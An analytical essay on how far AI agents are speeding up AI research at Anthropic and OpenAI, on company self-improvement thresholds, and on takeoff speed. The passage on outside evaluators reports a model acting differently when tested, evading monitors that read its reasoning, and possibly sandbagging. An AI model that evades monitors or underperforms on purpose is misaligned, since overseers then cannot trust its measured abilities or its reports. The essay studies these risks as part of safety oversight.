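Nobody knows how many algorithmic improvements remain for more capable AI to find. In a July note (METR, 2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the feedback loop. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and experiments and the possibility that AI's new skills might apply only to research. They find none of these reasons overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

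A company could test the apple-picking condition directly by giving each new generation of its models the same code, which no agent has worked on, and measuring how much each one improves it. Every model has to start from the original code. If it started where its predecessor stopped, the easy improvements would already be gone, and it would look weaker than it is.

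## How much AI research do agents do inside AI companies today?

Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research is done by agents. Both companies benefit from high expectations, and most of the figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of running time, because research progress is harder to measure. The figures are still the best practical test of the throughput view so far. Agents at OpenAI run for several times as many hours as the researchers work, so if an agent's hour contributed as much as a researcher's, research there should be going several times as fast as it would without agents.

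### Code at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have cited a figure of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

The number of lines of code the typical engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

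Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have had an engineer spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth much less to it than four years of labour.

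Anthropic's staff gave a lower estimate of the gain. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds the estimate plausible but thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Others are more doubtful. METR had criticized an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. The AI safety group Redwood Research also doubted the fourfold figure, judging by the title of its piece *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

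There is better evidence that Claude can handle loosely defined engineering problems. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This work would normally take a person two to three working days, or eight to twelve times as many hours.

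Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. However, another copy of Claude judged which attempts succeeded, and it may miss some of the same mistakes as the agent.

### A quarter of the work at Anthropic

Counting code leaves out most of what researchers do. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to cover all of the company's AI R&D. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index.

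The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude rated the findings on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads" the work, completing most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise.

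In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. In an example of Claude-led work from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

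Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time, so Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the possible speedup. If Claude did the 26% it leads instantly and the rest took as long as it would without AI, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's help also halved the time people spent on the roughly 64% they share with it, research would go about 2.4 times as fast, and most of that speedup would come from work that Claude doesn't lead.

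The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. A category adds its full weight to the total when Claude reaches AL4 in it, even if Claude was just below that level before. Claude's ratings of its own contribution could also be wrong in either direction, particularly where people made decisions in conversation and left no record. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor these measurements.

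### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures how long its agents run. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure includes the time of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. Before June, agents logged fewer total hours than people.

By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak. The median researcher's daily use had risen from just over $600 in August to $2,400 at list prices. Udinmwen reports that top users spent up to $23,000 a day.

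OpenAI sorted the agents' output tokens using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, most of the tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. By August that category had grown, and agents were also doing much more technical support and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the tokens.

The technical support seems useful. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

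Agents also complete more tasks without help. Their rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, to 46%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve, because they succeed much more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). An agent given equal numbers of these tasks would succeed at 52% of them, while one given three monitoring tasks for every coding task would succeed at about 66%. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the improvement.

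These rates are low compared with benchmark results. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks of at least 16 hours with 50% reliability, while OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on much shorter research tasks. The models and scoring differ, but the gap is another reason to doubt that benchmark time horizons show how much of a researcher's work an agent can take over.

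### Why hasn't research sped up in proportion?

OpenAI says its overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures. The standard growth equation predicts the same, even if an agent's hour of work is as good as a person's. Adding 5.7 agents for each researcher makes the workforce 6.7 times as large, but with λ at 0.5, research would go only about 2.6 times as fast because the agents and people would duplicate some of one another's work.

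Many agent hours also accomplish less than human hours. If an agent watches a training run all night, that counts as a full night of work, though a person might have checked the run twice or not at all. Hours that an agent spends failing count too. But the agent that fixed the crashing training jobs did days of work in two hours, so running time can also understate an agent's contribution.

Checking agents' work takes up much of the time saved. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop", low-quality material that agents produce in bulk. Anthropic says human review of code has become a bottleneck. An engineer who spent five hours a week on review in 2024 would need 40 hours, a full working week, to read eight times as much code with the same care.

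At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed code change before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it still leaves many bugs for people to find.

The problem affects mathematics as well as code. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

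People also still do most of the planning. In the interviews, the OpenAI researchers credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. At Anthropic, staff working with AI come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them. Claude's suggestions for the next step in an investigation are still usually worse than a researcher's good decisions.

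The small share of tokens that goes to planning is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision that takes one paragraph can determine a month of coding. The division of labour is also changing. OpenAI's researchers said its coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra, and one of them had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

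The best evidence that chips are scarce is what happened after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on August 7, having found signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and work on other models quickly took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, though these may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

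Human researchers face most of the same limits. If OpenAI hired thousands more people, they would also duplicate one another's work, need someone to review it and wait for chips. The gap between hours and progress is therefore strong evidence that hours worked are a poor measure of progress, but weak evidence that AI needs human-level general intelligence to speed up research.

### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

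The most direct outside evidence on the pace of research comes from METR's evaluation at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data on models, computing and staff, and took no payment.

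Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the faster rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

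The size of the acceleration is much less certain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Whether unreleased models are counted also affects the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

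Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Most of the benchmark tasks are also well defined, and faster progress on them doesn't necessarily mean faster progress on open-ended research.

The result still surprised people who had expected only a small speedup. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

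#### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled the effective amount of research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that increase. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If each used to provide half the progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software used to provide two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.
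2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

Cotra compares this speedup to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring more people, no matter how many.

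The estimate depends heavily on the second step. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, software would improve two to three times as fast with only about three to five times the labour. Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speedup of researchers' work would double overall progress.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's tenfold figure. People are not good at estimating how much AI helps them, which weakens the support these reports give to Cotra's figure.

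### Controlled trials of developers

A 2025 randomized trial by METR with 16 experienced developers showed how far off such estimates can be. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes how the developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

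The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, as Willison noted at the time. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that they still believed AI was speeding them up. The trial is little evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust surveys. Anthropic cites this kind of finding to explain why its fourfold figure is probably too high.

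METR began a new trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. If the people who benefit most from AI stay away, a trial will underestimate the benefit. Bowley warns that posts presenting an 18% productivity boost as the trial's finding are therefore wrong. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

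In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would reject some AI-written code that had passed automatic tests. A maintainer may object that a change is hard to read or doesn't suit the rest of the project, so a count of successful tasks can include code that maintainers wouldn't accept.

Six more recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six also fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, according to a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

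In an OpenAI survey of 101 researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If they meant that six people with agents are worth ten without, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. That is far below the estimates at Anthropic. However, respondents may have been reluctant to give up more colleagues because the team would also lose those colleagues' knowledge and judgement.

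| What the figure measures | Compared with no AI or an earlier period |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their output, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Anthropic staff's informal estimate, November 2026 | About 12 times |
| Value of a person with agents, implied by OpenAI's survey | About 1.7 times |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
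| Developers' speed in the 2025 trial | 0.84 times |

The figures in the table measure different things, so the true figure need not be in the middle. A researcher could write eight times as much code but do only twice as much useful research, and the company's progress could speed up by even less.

### Measuring it better

Measures of how quickly models improve have two drawbacks. METR points out that they lag, because faster research shows up only once a company has a better model. Analysts also have to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and extra computing power. Tests of the models themselves give earlier warning but are becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

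Companies could instead track the share of their research spending that goes to computing and other capital rather than staff. A rising share may mean that machines are replacing labour, or only that chips have become more expensive. Companies could also record how researchers spend their time. If researchers went from spending a tenth of their week on planning to spending half of it, agents would probably have taken over much of their other work, and planning would be the next bottleneck. OpenAI's November report included both the cost of agents relative to human labour and how researchers spend their time.

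A company may still be able to run controlled trials even if nobody will work without AI. It could give a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the other teams. Every team would have some AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part, and the difference between the teams' results would show how much the new model added. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had the new model could judge the results.

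### Which bars have agents reached?

AI clearly helps with AI research. It diagnoses faults, monitors training and writes most of Anthropic's code. METR found some acceleration in every analysis it tried, though the lowest estimate was only 1.1 times.

It is harder to judge whether agents match a human researcher. If AI led 26% of the work of 1,000 researchers, it would be leading work that takes up 260 people's time, which by volume is far more than one researcher's output. But those tasks are spread across many people's jobs, and people still choose and supervise them and turn the results into a better model. The company data show agents matching researchers on many well-defined tasks, but they don't show an agent or group of agents producing a researcher's worth of usable research without human direction.

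The data don't show self-sustaining acceleration either. A pace that doubles once and then stays there would not qualify. OpenAI's chip supply has grown considerably since 2025, and Anthropic's computing power and staff have grown too, so nobody has observed what would happen without that growth. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

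## Where do AI companies set the threshold in their safety rules?

Leading AI companies publish safety policies that name the abilities at which a model calls for stronger safeguards. Most of these abilities are dangerous because of what a user could do with them, such as making a biological weapon. The ability to do AI research is included mainly because of what it could lead to. Anthropic reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that automated AI R&D could by itself speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. Because a rule needs a definite threshold, each company has had to decide how much research ability calls for stronger safeguards.

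### The criteria

The current version of Anthropic's safety rules took effect on July 8, 2026, and a model can cross its threshold in two ways. The first is if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5". The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the best sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

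Anthropic illustrates what doubling the rate of progress would mean with an example year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, two such years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

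OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model is High if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI R&D. OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but it still rated new models as High or Critical in November.

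The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two criteria. A model meets the acceleration criterion if its use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than in the past. It meets the automation criterion if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost.

| Company | Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
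| Anthropic | Could replace the whole research staff at up to five times the cost | Throughput |
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, largely because of automation | Pace |
| OpenAI, High | Worth a mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher | Throughput |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Likeness to a researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Pace |
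| Google DeepMind | Could do all the work of any team improving AI, at similar cost | Throughput |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than in the past | Pace |

None of these criteria requires human-level general intelligence, since a system could meet all of them and still be unable to run a school or negotiate a contract. The pace criteria don't require an AI that resembles a researcher either. A large collection of narrow systems would meet them if together they made progress fast enough.

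The replacement criteria require a broad range of research skills. Anthropic's research staff choose problems and decide when to abandon an approach, so an AI that replaced all of them would need research taste as well as engineering skill. If the generality view is right that this takes broad intelligence, such an AI would also be good at most other office work. Anthropic can apply its test without knowing whether that is true.

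OpenAI's High level requires much less. If every researcher gained an equally productive assistant, research labour would double. With λ at 0.5, the standard growth equation implies that software would then improve about 41% faster. People could still make every important decision. High is therefore a demanding form of useful contribution, while the pace criteria are closer to self-sustaining acceleration, although a company can meet them while its staff and computing power are still growing.

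*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a more recent proposal that does concern general ability. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one of the tests, but has not said where the limits should be.

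### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic used to set a threshold at roughly the level of a human researcher. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, the lower of two AI R&D thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress, which Anthropic also described as two years of progress in one year.

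The current policy keeps the acceleration threshold but now compares AI with the entire research staff instead of a junior researcher. This makes sense if a junior researcher is a poor unit for measuring AI. Claude can take hours to find a fault that would take an engineer days, yet its suggestions are usually worse than a researcher's good decisions. So for a long time it might do far more work than any junior employee without being able to do everything a junior employee does.

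But there is now no formal warning level between useful contribution and near-complete automation. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking a large acceleration before full automation, and the same criticism applies here. The acceleration criterion partly addresses this, and Anthropic concedes that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

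Google DeepMind, by contrast, removed the numerical example from its framework in September 2025. The February version had given a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The change leaves the company more room for judgement, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### How a company decides

Anthropic and OpenAI each make the decision themselves. Anthropic's experts draft a risk report every three to six months, colleagues comment on it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

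OpenAI has relied heavily on benchmarks. The system card for GPT-5.2, the document OpenAI published about that model's safety in December 2025, lists four tests of self-improvement:

- OpenAI PRs tests whether a model can make code changes that OpenAI's own staff once made.
- MLE-Bench uses machine-learning contests.
- PaperBench asks a model to reproduce the results of published AI papers.
- OPQA consists of problems that each held up a major OpenAI project by at least a day.

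OPQA is the most relevant to the High level, because solving one of its problems could have saved researchers significant time. But all four tests measure what a model can do with a problem somebody has already chosen, while the High level concerns how much more the whole research staff gets done. A model might do well on the tests but help little because checking its work takes too long. It might also help a great deal by watching training runs overnight, which none of the tests covers.

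None of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement, according to their system card. A few months later, on November 17, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell short. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released to the public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for acknowledging the High rating rather than avoiding the question, but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough if they mattered most.

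The rating is evidence that an AI can do the work of a capable engineering assistant while people still lead the research. If the model were found able to improve itself without them, the rating would be Critical.

#### Is Anthropic close to its own line?

Anthropic's models seem much closer to meeting one of its two criteria than the other. They seem far from meeting the criterion of replacing the company's research staff. In August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI R&D, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

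They are much closer on pace. METR estimates that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, just short of a doubling, but Anthropic's policy also requires comparing the current pace with the one it would expect now without AI's help. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively concluded, progress without AI would be about 1.18 times as fast as before, and the current pace is about 1.6 times that. If progress is instead 2.8 times as fast as before, the top of METR's confidence interval, the current pace is just over twice what it would be without AI.

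This reading of the rule is rough, because METR's estimate depended heavily on how it analyzed the benchmarks and the baseline period already included some help from AI. It still suggests that AI could double the pace of progress while people make most of the decisions. If so, Anthropic's models would cross the threshold for pace long before they could replace the company's staff.

The same pace would fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speedup. So two companies with identical models and progress could reach opposite conclusions about whether they had passed their most serious threshold.

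### An intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

OpenAI also has two public goals for automated research, separate from its safety levels. One, set in autumn 2025, was to build an automated research intern by September 2026, and on September 6 OpenAI announced that it had succeeded. The intern handles well-defined tasks that people set, some of them several days long.

The automated AI researcher, due by March 2028, is supposed to advance deep learning (the field behind today's models) and alignment (making AI act as people intend). OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision and enable "iterative improvements". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The main difference is therefore who defines the problem. Defining the problem is also where agents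 have been weakest in tests of open-ended research.

Neither goal includes a required success rate. An agent could complete some tasks that take days and still fail most of them, and in October OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A company would keep checking the work of a human intern with that record. But OpenAI can run thousands of copies of its AI intern, so even an unreliable one can add a lot of labour on tasks where mistakes are easy to find.

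The intern seems to be a lower bar than High. OpenAI announced the intern three days after the date on the system card for GPT-6 Astra. That was its most capable public model at the time, and OpenAI had not rated it as High. The announcement may have been based partly on unreleased models, so it isn't certain that the intern is the lower bar.

The automated researcher that OpenAI has promised to build could be much closer to Critical. Even if it were not superhuman, it would meet OpenAI's other test for that level if copies of it made progress five times as fast for several months. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI would therefore need those safeguards before it could safely finish building the researcher.

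OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that useful research automation does not prove that a rapid version is worth pursuing. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the hard part of automating AI research is keeping people involved in the improvement.

### Objections to the thresholds

Critics complain that important terms are undefined. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* asks how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from today's models, which already beat people at some narrow research tasks. The essay also points out that OpenAI never defines the safeguards a Critical model would need, so nobody can check in advance whether the company is ready for one.

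OpenAI also has a Critical level for cybersecurity, and people dispute whether the company has passed it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought it might already have done so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if such an attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Faster research leaves even more room for disagreement, because it shows up as a gradual change in many measurements rather than as a single event that people can examine.

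The essay mainly calls for outside evaluators to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the companies profit from continuing. It notes that in the GPT-5.5 system card, outside groups had tested the model's biological and hacking abilities, but nobody outside OpenAI had tested self-improvement. This seems the strongest of the objections, since vague criteria do the most harm when the company that wrote them also interprets them.

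The companies accept part of it. Pachocki wants their safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic promises an outside review of its risk reports, but its policy requires one only when both a model has crossed the AI R&D threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. Anthropic normally decides whether those conditions are met, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

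Outside evaluators would face a further problem if models behave differently when they recognize a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model that sandbagged on PaperBench would look less capable than it is. The pace criteria have an advantage here because a real doubling in the pace of a company's progress would be harder to hide.

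Thresholds based on the observed pace of progress are slow to trigger. If OpenAI waited to see a fivefold pace sustained for three months, it would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Anthropic avoids some of this delay by counting a doubling that it expects, even before it happens. It also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has already analyzed publicly.

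### What happens when a model crosses the line

OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's plans for a model past its threshold include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage by employees or AI systems. Anthropic also recommends that every company at this level protect its models against theft by well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states.

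Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard whatever its competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The argument has some force, but every company can make it about the others, so none of them would have to stop.

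Anthropic still makes some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It promises to delay development and release as needed if it has a model past the AI R&D threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer had a significant lead. More generally, the commitments are meant to keep Anthropic in line with its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

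## How does the minimum ability affect the speed of a takeoff?

Safety rules that take effect at a threshold only work if companies have time to act before AI becomes much more capable. How much time they have depends partly on how capable AI must be before it speeds up its own development. The lower this requirement is, the earlier the speed-up starts. But progress can still become very fast after an early start, so a low requirement does not guarantee a slow takeoff.

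### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a well-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. That version, he argued, would already transform the world. If he is right, AI would not go from having little effect to an overwhelming one in a single step.

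This kind of takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. To double in four years, an economy must grow about 19% a year, while at 3% a year doubling takes about 23 years.

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff, AI also helps with research early. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that early systems speed up AI progress a little, intermediate ones more, and systems close to human level do the vast majority of the research. The early stages therefore take slightly less time than people would expect, and the later stages take much less.

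A sudden takeoff is more likely if AI lacks some essential ingredient until late in its development. Astral Codex Ten describes a world where a single insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into real intelligence, and AI jumps from far below human level to human level or beyond. People who expect such a jump often compare it to human evolution, because human and chimpanzee brains are biologically similar but humans can do far more with theirs. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology. AI companies do try to make each model more useful, so they are less likely to leave such a large gain undiscovered.

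Suppose people working without AI would need eight years to build an AI that can do all AI research. If the minimum ability AI needs to help is low, AI speeds up each quarter of this work more than the one before. If the minimum is high, AI gives no help until the work is finished.

| Quarter of the work | Speed-up with a low bar | Months with a low bar | Months with a high bar |
|---|---|---|---|
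| First | 1.25 times | 19 | 24 |
| Second | 2 times | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 4 times | 6 | 24 |
| Last | 8 times | 3 | 24 |
| Total | | 40 | 96 |

With the low bar, full automation comes almost five years sooner, and progress is only 25% faster than normal for the first year and a half. But the last quarter of the work takes three months, so people would have little time to react if they waited until the acceleration was obvious.

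The high bar gives people 56 more months to prepare, but companies can keep buying chips during that time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, there would be more than 250 times as many chips when AI became able to help, and its owner could run proportionally more copies from the first day. Even if duplicated effort reduced the benefit to the square root of 250, research would go about 16 times as fast as with the earlier supply. Limits on power and money may slow the growth in chips, which would make the jump smaller.

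Agents have helped with AI research well before reaching human-level general intelligence, and METR attributes much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. This contradicts the simplest form of the high-bar view, in which AI can't speed up AI research until it reaches that level.

Research could still speed up suddenly later, when AI takes over the last human tasks. Under Amdahl's law, AI that does 90% of the work can make research at most ten times as fast, and automating the remaining 10% removes that limit. If those last tasks require a general mind, both views would be partly right, because AI would start helping early and gradually, but the largest jump in speed would come only with broad ability.

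### Returns to research effort

Once AI does all the research, better software increases the research workforce, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. In the standard growth equation, *r* is λ ÷ β, where λ measures the extent to which extra labour speeds up research and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

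If *r* is 2, doubling all the research done so far doubles software quality twice. If *r* is 0.5, it improves quality by only 41%. Assuming the effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort, with improvements in software. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold, but the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include it.

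Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort, partly because ideas move between fields. Residual connections, for example, came to language models largely from computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the work behind them. Chan and colleagues also point out that computing power was growing quickly over the same period. Some of the gains credited to research in the estimates may have depended on that growth, in which case *r* would be lower without it. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in how models use tools, and including these could raise *r*.

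Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's staff and spending on computing. They put annual logarithmic growth at about 0.85 for staff, 1.3 for computing and 1.1 for software efficiency. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight in research input, which therefore grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth in software efficiency by the growth in research input gives an *r* of 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96.

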